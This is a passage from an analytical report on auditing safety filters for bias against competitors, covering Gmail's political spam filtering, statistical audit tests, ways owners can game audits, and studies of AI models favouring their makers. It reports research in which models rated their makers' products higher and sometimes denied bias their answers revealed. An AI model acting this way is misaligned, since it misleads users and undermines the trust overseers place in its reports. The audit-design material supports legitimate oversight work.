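A matched-pair test needs fewer items. The auditor submits the same file, message or request twice, once under the rival's name and once under another, and looks at the pairs in which the gate gave different verdicts. Suppose 40 pairs out of 1,000 get different verdicts, and 30 of those go against the rival. Gates sometimes change their minds for no visible reason, so some disagreement is normal. But if the name made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 10, in either direction, is

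$$2\sum_{k=30}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{40} \approx 0.002$$

so chance is a poor explanation.

The probability does not measure the size of the effect. The gate blocked the rival's version 20 more times in 1,000, a difference of two percentage points. If the auditor had needed 100,000 pairs to find the same 40 disagreements, the probability would be just as low, but the difference would be a trivial 0.02 points. An auditor can get more disagreements by choosing borderline items, since gates block obvious viruses whoever made them, but the result then applies only to borderline items.

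The test is valid only if the two submissions differ in name alone, which is nearly impossible to arrange with a reputation system. An auditor can put a rival's name on a file but can't copy the rival's signing key, the age of its web domain or its thousands of clean installs. Even with the rival's help, the submissions would differ in history as well as name. Order matters too, because the system may treat the second copy of an unusual message as the start of a spam campaign, so the auditor should toss a coin to decide which version goes first.

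Such tests often need accounts under fake names, which many services' terms forbid, so the service's owner can close the auditor's accounts or threaten to sue. An owner that knows about a test can also prepare for it. Mindcraft's comparison of Microsoft's greeting cards with Blue Mountain's had this weakness, because it took place after Blue Mountain had sued.

### Campaign e-mail in Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo

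The best-documented attempt to test a safety system for bias concerns political parties. Google doesn't compete with either American party, but the parties compete with each other for votes and donations, and showing that a filter favours one of them takes the same kind of proof as showing that it disadvantages a rival company. An earlier test by The Markup (2020) found that Gmail sent half of all political e-mail to a "promotions" folder and 40% to spam.

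For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues opened 102 new accounts at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and signed up for e-mail from both 2020 presidential candidates and more than 200 candidates for Congress. The accounts received 318,108 messages between July and November 2020. In accounts that the researchers left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican e-mails as spam and 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook marked 95.8% of Democratic e-mails as spam and 75.4% of Republican ones, and Yahoo's spam rate was about 14 percentage points higher for Democratic e-mails.

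Iqbal's team knew that these were raw rates. They wrote that candidates from both parties would ideally have sent identical messages, but researchers can't tell campaigns what to send, so they used propensity score matching. A statistical model estimated the probability that an e-mail came from a particular party, based on features such as its length, readability and number of links. The researchers then paired each e-mail from that party with one from the other that had almost the same probability, and discarded e-mails without a good match. They did this once for features of form and again for each of six groups of topics. In Gmail, the gap between the parties stayed above 40 percentage points in every matched set.

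Matching can only balance what researchers measure, and Iqbal's team didn't match on the sender. The only sender information they had was the mail server's address. Most campaigns used a few large marketing firms, and the team thought a filter was unlikely to penalise messages for coming from those firms. But a filter can also keep a record of the campaign's own domain, including how many people complained about its earlier mail. If Republican campaigns had worse records, matching on length and topic wouldn't reveal it.

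The team's other experiment gives some support to this explanation. When the researchers moved every message out of the spam folder every five days, Gmail's spam rate for Republican e-mail fell from 67.6% to about 5%, so the filter evidently responded strongly to the recipient's actions. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that the filters might also have learned from voters who marked certain campaigns' messages as spam, and saw no reason to think that any of the companies had acted deliberately. Politics alone also doesn't easily explain why Outlook and Yahoo leaned towards the Republicans.

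Google told Axios that political affiliation had "absolutely no bearing" on how Gmail sorts mail, according to *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022). In April 2022, three Republican committees filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission based on the study, *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (2022), which treated the filtering as an unlawful gift to Democrats. The commission dismissed it. According to *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, the Republican National Committee (RNC) later sued Google, again relying on the study, and the researchers objected to the RNC's interpretation of their findings.

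In 2025 Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, ran something close to the ideal test. It sent pairs of e-mails that were identical except for the donation link. One linked to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, and the other to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. Gmail sent the WinRed version to spam with a warning and the ActBlue version to the inbox, Townhall reported. In August Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to Google's parent company that partisan filtering might break consumer protection law (Ferguson, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, 2025).

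Changing the link in an e-mail also changed the sending history associated with that link. Krebs on Security (2025) reported data from Koli-Lõks, an Estonian firm that runs spam traps. Spam traps are unused addresses, so they receive mail mainly from senders who have scraped or bought lists. In the last week of July 2025, WinRed's e-mails hit the firm's traps nearly four times as often as ActBlue's. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs the blocklist SURBL, saw the same pattern and said it had nothing to do with the messages' content.

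These counts aren't adjusted for volume either, so WinRed would hit more traps if it sent more mail. But a sender that writes only to people who signed up should hit hardly any, however much it sends. Targeted Victory showed convincingly that the link affected the filter's verdict. The spam traps suggest a legitimate reason for that effect, but they can't show that Google's filter gave the link's reputation the right weight.

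### How often do blocks turn out to be wrong?

The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test, which compares the results of decisions across groups. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers do, the bank has probably held minority applicants to a higher standard. For a safety gate, the test compares how often blocks of rivals and non-rivals turn out to be mistakes. An owner that blocks rivals on weaker evidence should be wrong about them more often. The auditor doesn't need to know which signals the gate used.

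The test assumes that both groups' blocked items are about equally risky on average. Suppose a gate blocks every item with at least a 50% chance of being harmful. If ordinary companies' blocked items each have a 90% chance of being harmful, 10% of those blocks will be wrong. If the rival's blocked items each have a 60% chance, 40% will be wrong. The test would indicate strong bias against the rival, even though the gate used the same threshold for everyone.

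Comparing the share of wrong blocks across companies can also hide real bias. Suppose the owner lowers the blocking threshold to 0.3 for the rival and keeps it at 0.5 for everyone else. Of every 100 rival items the system blocks, 90 carry a risk of 0.9 and 10 carry a risk of 0.4, so about 15 blocks are wrong. If other companies' blocked items all carry a risk of 0.6, about 40 in 100 of those blocks are wrong. The rival appears to be favoured, even though the system blocked ten of its items that it would have allowed from any other company.

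In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and concluded that the outcome test could give misleading results there. Their alternative, the threshold test, uses how often police search people and how often they find something to estimate both the spread of risk in each group and the threshold applied to that group. An auditor of a safety gate could do the same with block rates and error rates. However, the method depends on a statistical model of how risk is distributed, and an owner accused of bias would dispute that model.

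Auditors also need a way to tell which blocks were wrong. Successful appeals are the easiest to count, but their number depends on who appeals and how willing the owner is to admit a mistake. In Apple's figures, for example, complaints in the EU succeed far more often than appeals worldwide. A rival with a legal department may appeal against every block, including justified ones, and so have a low success rate, while a hobbyist may appeal only when the mistake is obvious. It would be better for outside experts to examine a random sample of blocked items from each group.

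### Before and after the owner's own launch

An auditor can also check whether the system's errors against competitors increased when its owner entered their market. If the owner started treating them worse then, the error rate should rise at about that time. The auditor needs a comparison group that the owner's entry doesn't affect, because safety checks constantly change for other reasons.

Suppose a phone maker launches a photo app. In the year before the launch, its malware scanner flagged 0.3% of harmless updates to other companies' photo apps and 0.3% of harmless updates to music apps. In the year after, it flagged 0.9% and 0.5%. If the music apps are a fair guide, the scanner became stricter with everyone by 0.2 points, which leaves 0.4 points of the photo apps' 0.6-point rise unexplained. An auditor comparing four error rates instead of two needs about twice as many items in each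 group and period to detect a difference of the same size.

The calculation assumes that, without the launch, errors for photo apps would have risen only as much as errors for music apps. But a big launch can attract criminals who flood the market with fake photo apps, and a scanner that responds to the fakes will make more mistakes about real photo apps. Auditors can partly test the assumption by checking whether the two groups' error rates moved together in earlier years.

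The RNC's lawsuit alleged that Gmail sent the committee's e-mails to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022, and that this stopped once the RNC sued in October, although it sent even more mail before the November election. The increase in mail strengthens the argument, because Iqbal's team had found that Gmail tended to mark a larger share of campaign mail as spam in weeks when more of it arrived. But without figures for other bulk senders over the same months, nobody can tell whether Google stopped singling out the RNC, changed its filter for everyone or responded to some change in the RNC's own mailings.

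In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. It denied an injunction partly because the RNC itself said the problem had stopped. It rejected most of the other claims because the RNC wasn't a Gmail user, so the judges never had to weigh the statistics.

A July 2026 study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, from the universities of Iowa and Alabama, used timing to estimate losses. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports that first-time donations through WinRed fell 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo between 30 June and 15 September 2025. Targeted Victory complained to Google on 30 June, and Google stopped using an outside blocklist that had been wrongly flagging WinRed's mail on 15 September. Earlier, from February to April, first-time donations from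 Outlook users had dropped by 83%. Ellis and Powell estimated the total loss at 142,126 donations worth $117 million.

That comes to more than $800 per missing donation, which is a lot for a first gift by e-mail unless the figure includes what those donors would have given later. Before attributing the whole drop to filtering, one would also want to know how first-time donations to ActBlue, or donations to WinRed from people who never saw the e-mails, changed over the same weeks. If an outside list was at fault, the error was real and costly but did not start with Google. As with the list that cut off Harris Interactive in 2000, other companies would have been filtering mail on one organisation's judgement.

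Google has since made a better test possible. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) reports that since 8 September, campaigns of either party can bypass much of Gmail's spam filtering if they register their sending domain and keep user spam reports below 0.3% of messages. Amanda Elliott, a Republican strategist, said this might show whether Republicans' e-mails go to spam because of their politics or because of poor mailing practices. Someone with access to the records could compare campaigns just above and just below the limit, which pose nearly the same risk.

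### Do AI models favour their makers?

An AI model can disadvantage a competitor without blocking anything, by recommending its maker's products or describing a rival's as less safe. This favoritism is easier to test for than bias in a spam filter because the auditor writes the whole request and can change a single word.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each word. A neutral model would favour itself about half the time. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured themselves between 87% and 98% of the time.

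When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through its API, the preference disappeared. Without the instructions that OpenAI adds on its website, the model apparently couldn't identify itself. Adding one line identifying it as ChatGPT brought the preference back, to over 90%. When the line instead identified it as a competing model, GPT-4o favoured its real name less than 1% of the time. This is a matched-pair test, because the model, the task and the other words stay the same and only the claimed identity changes. Auditors usually test through the API because it is cheaper to automate, so they may miss a bias that ordinary users encounter.

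Lehr's team then asked the models for advice on more practical matters, including a proposal for security software built on different companies' models. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated the GPT-powered version 5.74 out of 7 and the Gemini-powered version 5.62. When it was told it was Gemini, it rated them 5.60 and 5.88. The models favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of the 24 comparisons, and instructing them to be neutral made almost no difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent, and once rated a medical chatbot that ran on Claude safer than one that ran on Gemini. Differences this small could decide between two similar products, but they wouldn't outweigh a large gap in quality.

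Those models are now old, and results from 2026 are mixed. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), researchers had several AI models judge plans for defending computer networks, then swapped the labels so that, for example, ChatGPT's plan appeared under Claude's name. Judges' scores changed by 0.0 on average when a plan carried their own name. Perhaps labels have little effect when judges have a detailed plan to assess, or perhaps some judges, like GPT-4o through the API, couldn't identify which name was theirs.

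*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether models play down controversies involving the company that made them, using a method registered in advance so that the researchers couldn't adjust it to get a result. It found this bias in models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not in those from Google, Meta or Alibaba. The size of the bias differed fourfold between xAI and OpenAI. For every company except OpenAI, the gap was larger than any produced by a million random reshufflings of the data.

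Some of this bias may come from what a company adds around a model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how Meta's chatbot and other models answered 50 sensitive questions about Meta. The chatbot's answers differed clearly from the other models' in nearly every category, but those of Llama 4, the downloadable model behind it, did not. The difference therefore probably came from the instructions, filters or extra training that Meta used for the chatbot. Auditors can rarely make this comparison, because most leading companies don't release their models for download.

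Real differences in quality can also look like favouritism, just as real differences in risk can with spam filters. Models often prefer their own answers to other models' answers, but *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known correct answers and found that much of this preference was deserved, because the stronger models' answers were better. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reduced the problem by having GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a Llama model each rewrite the same people's résumés. When the models compared their own versions with a competitor's, some favoured their own much more strongly than others did.

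In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked more than 2,000 questions on ten topics and found that Gemini and GPT strongly favoured American companies and culture, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced. This finding doesn't by itself show unfairness to foreign rivals, because an American company that sells the most of something will come up often in honest recommendations.

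Test questions are also usually short and include no information about the person asking. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a study of brand preferences in 102 models, acknowledges that such questions may not predict what happens in real use. It also describes its results as a snapshot of models as companies served them between 30 September and 10 October 2026. Companies update their models often, so an audit can be out of date by the time a court considers it.

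All these experiments measure what models write about competitors. To test whether a filter turns competitors away, an auditor would send identical requests from two kinds of account, such as a university's and that of a company that trains its own models. Requests about training code, close to the edge of what Anthropic's filter on AI development catches, would reveal the most. Any difference in refusals would show that the filter's decisions depend on who is asking. But those decisions may also depend on how much Anthropic trusts an account, so the auditor would need to make the two accounts equally trustworthy in every respect except rivalry, which is hard to do, as with WinRed's link.

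### Why a gap doesn't reveal a motive

A good test can show that a safety system treats a rival worse and that the difference isn't due to chance, but it can't show why. An owner that gains from blocking rivals can end up with almost the same blocking threshold as one that merely ignores part of the harm its mistakes cause, and no audit of the systems' decisions could tell the owners apart.

*Value Leakage* (2026) found that AI models favoured the companies that made them and sometimes denied being biased when their answers showed that they were. The paper suggests that Claude's bias may come from the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. That document explains the company's mission and says that Claude is central to its commercial success, but it also says that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to privilege the company's interests when it helps people.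 The paper concludes that the bias was probably unintended. A company could produce the same pattern on purpose, and the model's answers would look no different.

People who have numbers but no evidence of motive tend to infer the motive from whatever else is available. In his letter to Google's parent company, Ferguson cited a 2018 news story about a leaked video of executives upset by Donald Trump's election, and argued that employees' known political preferences made the reports of biased filtering more credible. The video may show how some executives felt, but it doesn't show who set Gmail's filter or why. Daniel Calabretta, the trial judge in the RNC's case, called the RNC's claims "pure speculation" because it had offered no facts from which he could infer hostility or bad faith. Evidence of that kind would be in Google's own records, such as a note of who changed the filter, when and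 why.

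## Who could audit these systems, and how could an audit be cheated?

The owner of a safety gate controls the records of who changed it and why. An auditor needs either the owner's cooperation or a legal power to demand those records, and an owner under suspicion has an incentive to make itself look good. What an audit can establish therefore depends on how much the auditor can see and how easily the owner can stage what the auditor sees.

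### What each kind of access reveals

Outsiders can only submit items and see the verdicts. A regulator or hired auditor may also get the owner's logs and appeal records, the classifier and its labelled training data, or staff e-mails and chats. Each kind of access makes some of the five routes to exclusion easier to detect than others.

| Route to exclusion | Outside queries | Logs and appeal records | Classifier and training labels | Internal messages |
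|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate targeting | An unexplained gap | The date the rival's blocks began | A rule or list entry aimed at the rival | The motive |
| Rules that catch what rivals do | Which products the rule catches | When the rule changed | Whether the rule fits its stated purpose | Whom the drafters had in mind |
| Tilted threshold | A gap on borderline items | When the threshold moved | The threshold itself | Why someone chose it |
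| Neglected errors | How long a wrong flag lasts | How long each appeal waited | Too few clean examples from rivals | Whether anyone knew |
| False reports by outsiders | Whether a planted report works | Who sent the reports | Labels copied from other vendors | Usually nothing |

An outside tester can check whether a system acts on false reports by reporting one of their own harmless pages as dangerous and seeing whether the system blocks it. An auditor who can inspect the classifier might find that its threshold for blocking is low, but still wouldn't know the owner's motive.

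Only staff messages can settle whether a system's owner meant to exclude competitors, but they reveal little about how many products the system wrongly blocked, and staff can delete them or avoid writing them. Logs and appeal records probably give auditors the most evidence for the effort. They cover every decision, and the owner usually created these records before anyone accused it of wrongdoing.

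### Behaving well for the test

A company that knows which items an auditor will check can treat those items properly and leave the rest unchanged. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Reuters' reporting on Meta. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database, for scam advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up. This removed some real scams, but the regulators could no longer tell from their searches how common scams were.

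An owner may need to change very few answers. Suppose an auditor submits 200 harmless files from rivals and 200 from other companies, and will fail the gate if it flags the rivals' files more often by more than an agreed margin. The gate exceeds that margin by one percentage point. Each changed verdict moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a point, so the owner can pass by changing two verdicts. If $d$ is the true gap, $\varepsilon$ the margin and $n_{\min}$ the number of items in the smaller group, the owner must change at least

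$$m \ge (d-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$$

verdicts, rounded up. Godinot and colleagues derived this for groups of people, but the arithmetic is the same for files. Unequal groups make cheating easier. If only 40 of the 400 files came from rivals, two changed verdicts could hide an excess of five points.

Auditors can detect altered answers with canaries, items whose normal verdict they already know, for example because they submitted them earlier through an ordinary customer account. If the owner changes its answer on a canary, the auditor will notice. But suppose the owner can recognise one canary in five and changes two answers in 400 more or less at random. An auditor using five canaries will then catch it only about 2% of the time.

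Godinot's team therefore proposes hiding from the owner which verdicts the auditor checks. The owner and the auditor agree on a much larger set of items, say 2,000. The owner records a verdict on each and hands over a digital fingerprint of the whole list, so that it can't alter a verdict later. The auditor then looks up 400 verdicts at random using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that keeps a database's owner from learning which entry was fetched. By the team's formula, an owner that wanted to be 95% sure of hiding the same one-point excess would change about 220 verdicts, and five canaries would catch it about 37% of the time. A lookup takes roughly an eighth of a second in a one-gigabyte database.

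Changing 220 items makes the cheat safe, but an owner willing to gamble could change far fewer. An audit of 400 items is too small to measure a one-point gap reliably, and an honest owner with the same gap would often pass by luck. In simulations on three real datasets, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of catching a cheat. But on a dataset whose smallest group made up only 8% of the items, the chance stayed very small even with 50 canaries. Cheating against a single small rival would be similarly hard to catch.

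Canaries work better if they don't come from public data. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, showed that a regulator mustn't rely on public datasets, because a platform can easily use the same data to fool it. An auditor's own knowledge of the right answers, however, can expose manipulation. For a safety gate, the rival can supply this knowledge, because it has unpublished files that it knows are harmless. It also knows which of them the gate flagged, and those are the verdicts a cheating owner has to change.

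### Reasons that sound right

An owner can also mislead an auditor by giving false explanations for its decisions. A nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their race can blame their shoes. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that a person who gets a single explanation from a remote service can't rely on it to reveal discrimination, because the service can construct one that leaves out the real reason. Comparing many explanations can expose the lie, for example if another guest got in wearing the same shoes. An auditor who collects the reasons a system gave to hundreds of companies can look for contradictions that no single company would see.

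A false explanation can also cover a whole system. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as creating the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. Their program, LaundryML, searches for a short list of rules that closely matches an unfair model's decisions but looks considerably fairer. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such a list can also excuse the model's later decisions, and that the technique carries over to other models. They expect fairwashing to be hard to detect.

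Suppose a gate makes 10,000 decisions and its owner publishes simple rules that reproduce 98% of them. The other 200 decisions are unexplained, and if the gate wrongly blocked 60 products from rivals, all 60 could be among them. An auditor should therefore spend most of the time on these exceptions. The 2021 paper also suggests comparing all the simple explanations that fit about equally well. If some make the gate look fair and others make it look very unfair, the owner's choice of a flattering one is weak evidence that the gate is fair.

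An engineer who has to explain a year-old threshold will often reconstruct a sensible reason and believe it, so the explanation can be false without anyone lying.

### Records that are hard to fake

An owner will find it harder to invent reasons later if it has to record them at the time, in a log that nobody can rewrite undetected. Whenever someone changes a rule, a threshold or a list of trusted publishers, the system records the change, the time, the person and the reason. It then calculates a fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. The owner sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor each day. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the rules, but if someone edits a March entry in June, the log's fingerprints will no longer match the ones the auditor holds. Browsers already use public logs built on a similar principle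 to catch fraudulent website certificates.

Such a log would settle the disputes over timing that have mattered so much in court, but it can't reveal a change that nobody entered. To catch those changes, each verdict should carry the version number of the rules that produced it, and the auditor should rerun some old items on that version. A few mismatches near the threshold are normal, because the same classifier can score an item slightly differently on different chips.

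Past decisions are also the best source of surprise samples, because the owner can't go back and change them. Meta could anticipate the Japanese regulators because it could see their searches, but it couldn't have prepared for a random sample of the previous month's advertisements taken from its own records. To test new items, the auditor needs ordinary accounts that the owner can't recognise, and a legal right to open them.

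If an owner refuses to let anyone else run its classifier, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could help. The owner commits to one version of the classifier by publishing its fingerprint, then attaches to a verdict a mathematical proof that this version produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the classifier. According to Godinot and colleagues, such methods need the owner's active cooperation and can add a great deal of computing. The amount of computing grows with the size of the classifier because the owner has to prove the whole calculation, so proofs are currently more practical for a sample of verdicts than for every one.

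Special chips can also produce evidence of which program they run, but then the auditor has to trust the chip's maker. A confidential auditor can get similar assurance by running the classifier again, though this means running it twice. All these methods show only that the owner used the classifier it declared, not that the classifier is fair.

### Microsoft's technical committee

The most powerful auditors in this history were the three software experts who monitored Microsoft under the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002), which settled the federal antitrust case. Microsoft chose one, the governments suing it chose another, and those two chose the third. They could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the year before their appointment, and could not do other work for either for two years after their service. Microsoft paid them and gave them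 an office on its campus. They could read its source code, copy its documents, use its systems and interview its staff. Other companies could complain to them anonymously.

The committee's remit was competition, which included checking whether Microsoft gave other companies the technical information they needed to make their software work with Windows. The judgment let Microsoft withhold details that would weaken antivirus, encryption and similar systems. Before licensing security technology, Microsoft could require a company to have no history of software piracy, show a reasonable business need and pay for an outside check of its programs. This is much like the trusted access that AI companies now offer, except that the court required Microsoft's standards for vetting a business to be reasonable and objective, and the committee could look into complaints about them.

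On 31 December 2010 the committee had 6,018 open complaints about errors and gaps in the documentation, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011). Microsoft had more than 400 employees and contractors working on these documents, and the committee took over and revised one group of them itself. By April nearly all the complaints were resolved, and in May 2011 the governments let the judgment expire after eight and a half years, rather than the five originally planned.

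The committee could also check whether Microsoft had kept a promise. In 2011, the US Department of Justice reported that it had confirmed Microsoft's changes to Internet Explorer 9 after a complaint about third-party browser toolbars.

But the committee's members couldn't speak publicly about their work or testify, and nobody could use their findings in court to enforce the judgment. This secrecy may have made Microsoft's engineers more candid, though a rival the committee agreed with still had to persuade the governments to act. According to *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2007), the two sides agreed on one exception in 2007, letting the committee testify about whether Microsoft had left out any of the technical information it owed.

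Kolakowski (2011), in *Microsoft DOJ Antitrust Chapter Reaching Close*, reported that when the judgment expired, the Justice Department said its efforts had changed the competitive landscape. Because the department was assessing its own case, the improved documents are firmer evidence of what the committee achieved.

### The trustee inside Google

A privacy case in Britain came closer to the problem of safety gates. Google planned to remove third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people from site to site, from its Chrome browser. It gave privacy as the reason and offered replacement tools called the Privacy Sandbox. The CMA (2025) explains that it was worried Google would keep its own ability to track people while rivals lost theirs, and would favour its own advertising services. In February 2022 the CMA accepted binding commitments from Google, including one not to design the tools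 to favour itself. In *An update on our Privacy Sandbox commitments*, Google promised that changes to Chrome would apply to its own advertising products in the same way as to anyone else's.

Google appointed ING Bank as monitoring trustee, and the CMA (2022) approved the choice. According to the CMA, a technical expert, the firm S-RM, joined later, mainly to analyse who could access which data inside Google's systems. The CMA received quarterly reports, according to its *Google’s Privacy Sandbox commitments implementation and what comes next* (2023). In its report on the second and third quarters of 2024, the CMA (2024) wrote that the trustee hadn't told it of any breach.

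That record is less reassuring because the limits on Google's use of data never took effect. They were due to start when Google removed third-party cookies from Chrome, but it abandoned that plan. In October 2025 the CMA released Google from the commitments, although all fifteen organisations that responded to its consultation objected. Some feared that Google would revive the plan once monitoring ended. The CMA replied that it had no evidence of this.

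The supervision did produce useful information, including tests showing that publishers would earn materially less with Google's new tools than with cookies. Nobody can say how much this influenced Google, but without the commitments, rivals would have had little chance to examine the tools before Google imposed them. The CMA has since accepted commitments from Apple and Google on app review, which is closer to a safety gate.

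### Auditors who don't have to ask about rivals

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including Apple's and Google's app stores, to pay for an independent audit every year. They must publish the report but can leave out confidential material. If the auditor recommends changes, they have a month to adopt them or explain why not. The auditor checks the platform's complaints system and whether the platform enforces its terms objectively and proportionately, so an audit could expose a store that neglects small developers' appeals. The law tells platforms to assess risks such as illegal content and harm to elections or children, but not harm to competition. Competition falls under the Digital Markets Act, which requires gatekeepers to report on their own compliance and lets the Commission appoint outside experts to check them.

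These audits give outsiders an opinion on each of a platform's duties. Neither Microsoft's committee nor Google's trustee published such opinions. But the audits are only as reliable as the data behind them, and Godinot and colleagues list several cases in which platforms delayed or withheld data they had promised researchers or were legally required to provide.

AI companies will hire the newest auditors. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor who judges whether they work and a committee of independent directors. The controls cover the models' capabilities and alignment, including the risks of hacking and of biological and chemical weapons. *White House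 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, and the accord is voluntary.

Competition isn't among the listed risks. An auditor using this list would check whether a filter stops dangerous requests, so a filter that also refused every harmless request from rivals could pass. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would help lead the task force overseeing the accord. The chairman is Andrew Ferguson, who wrote to Google's parent company about partisan spam filtering, and he could raise the question of competition. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so competitors will decide together what counts as unsafe,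 which is another reason to monitor competition.

### Auditing a filter on AI development

The AI companies' auditors will soon have access to the relevant companies, and expanding their role would be simpler than creating a new body. An audit of a filter like Claude Fable 5's, which blocks some requests for help with building advanced AI models, could go as follows.

1. Before the auditor looks at any results, the provider writes down what the filter is for. If it has several purposes, such as slowing dangerous development and enforcing a contract, the provider says which rules serve which purpose. The auditor then looks for rules that none of them explains.
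2. The people who set the rules and the threshold don't report to anyone responsible for sales or products, and they don't see which customers a change would affect. If product staff ask for a change, the request goes into the log.
3. The auditor picks a past period without notice and collects the requests that the filter flagged. Someone else removes the customers' names. Expert reviewers then decide whether each request falls within the written purpose, and do the same for some that scored just below the threshold.
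4. The provider runs its own teams' requests through the same filter without blocking anything. If it exempts its staff from the real filter, it gives a reason in writing, and any outside developer to whom the reason also applies can ask for the same treatment.
5. Each refusal carries a reason code, with separate codes for danger and for breach of contract. The auditor compares the code with the rule that the log shows the filter applied.
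6. The provider answers appeals within two working days, and an outside reviewer decides the ones it rejects. The auditor compares how long rivals and other customers waited.

Running the filter on requests from the provider's own staff would be especially informative, because the provider knows what they were working on. The filter should flag requests from the provider's chip designers. If it also often flagged requests from lawyers or safety researchers, the provider would have found mistakes without asking customers about their work. The test would also show how much help a rival loses because of the filter.

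The two-day deadline is much shorter than the 30 days that the Microsoft judgment gave the company to settle or reject a complaint. A month is a long time for a developer halfway through training a model. If the provider missed the deadline on a request about AI development, it could let the request through, because a single answer rarely does immediate harm. It couldn't safely do that for a request about making a virus.

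### How many flags to check

Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that its safeguard would affect about 0.03% of requests. In a million requests that is 300, few enough for a small team to read them all. If the reviewers find that half of the flags were wrong, the margin of error on that share is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{300}}\approx 0.057$$

or about 6 percentage points either way. This is the widest the margin gets. If a tenth of the flags were wrong, it would be about 3.4 points. (The reviewers would know the share for those particular million requests exactly, apart from their own mistakes. The margin matters when they use it to judge the filter over a longer period.) Anthropic publishes no such share for this filter.

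Comparing rivals with other customers takes more data. If 150 of the flags came from each group, the margin on the difference between their error rates could be as wide as 11 points. Flags from one company tend to resemble each other, and Anthropic expected flags to come from fewer than 0.1% of its customer organisations. In the worst case, 300 flags from 30 companies would give the auditor no more information than 30 independent ones, with a margin of about 18 points. Taking a few flags from each of many companies would therefore be better than taking every flag from one busy week.

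Qualified reviewers will be harder to find than flagged requests. They have to understand how companies train large models, and many people with that knowledge work for a company that has a stake in the answer. The requests may also contain a rival's unreleased training code. Microsoft's committee had the right kind of rule, which barred members from working for Microsoft or its competitors for a year before they served and two years after. A similar rule here would exclude many of the best-qualified people.

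### Keeping attackers out and urgent blocks fast

Gate owners have good reason to resist this disclosure, since anyone who learns a filter's rules can evade them. Confidential auditors largely avoid the problem. Microsoft's committee read the company's source code under a confidentiality agreement, and an AI auditor could examine a classifier on the same terms. The public report would give error rates and waiting times, which are of little use to an attacker.

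When an urgent threat such as a new virus appears, the system's owner should block it within minutes, record the change and let the auditor review it afterwards. An emergency rule could expire after two weeks unless someone outside the team that wrote it agrees to renew it. Renewal would take little effort when the threat is real, and hasty rules would not stay in force just because nobody remembers them.

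Review after the fact doesn't prevent a rival's losses in the meantime. Blue Mountain, the greeting card company, won its injunction in late January, a month after Christmas. Fines or compensation for wrong blocks would help, but they would also make owners slower to block real threats. Confidentiality is also a problem, because the public has to trust auditors whose evidence it can't see. The companies under the AI accord will choose and pay their own auditors. Microsoft also paid, but its opponents picked one of the three experts and had a say in choosing another, which gave outsiders more reason to believe the experts.

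Each auditor with a copy of the classifier is another target for thieves. Someone who stole it could test harmful requests in private until one got through. It is safest for the auditor to work on the owner's premises and computers, as Microsoft's committee could, but the owner can then see which records the auditor opens.
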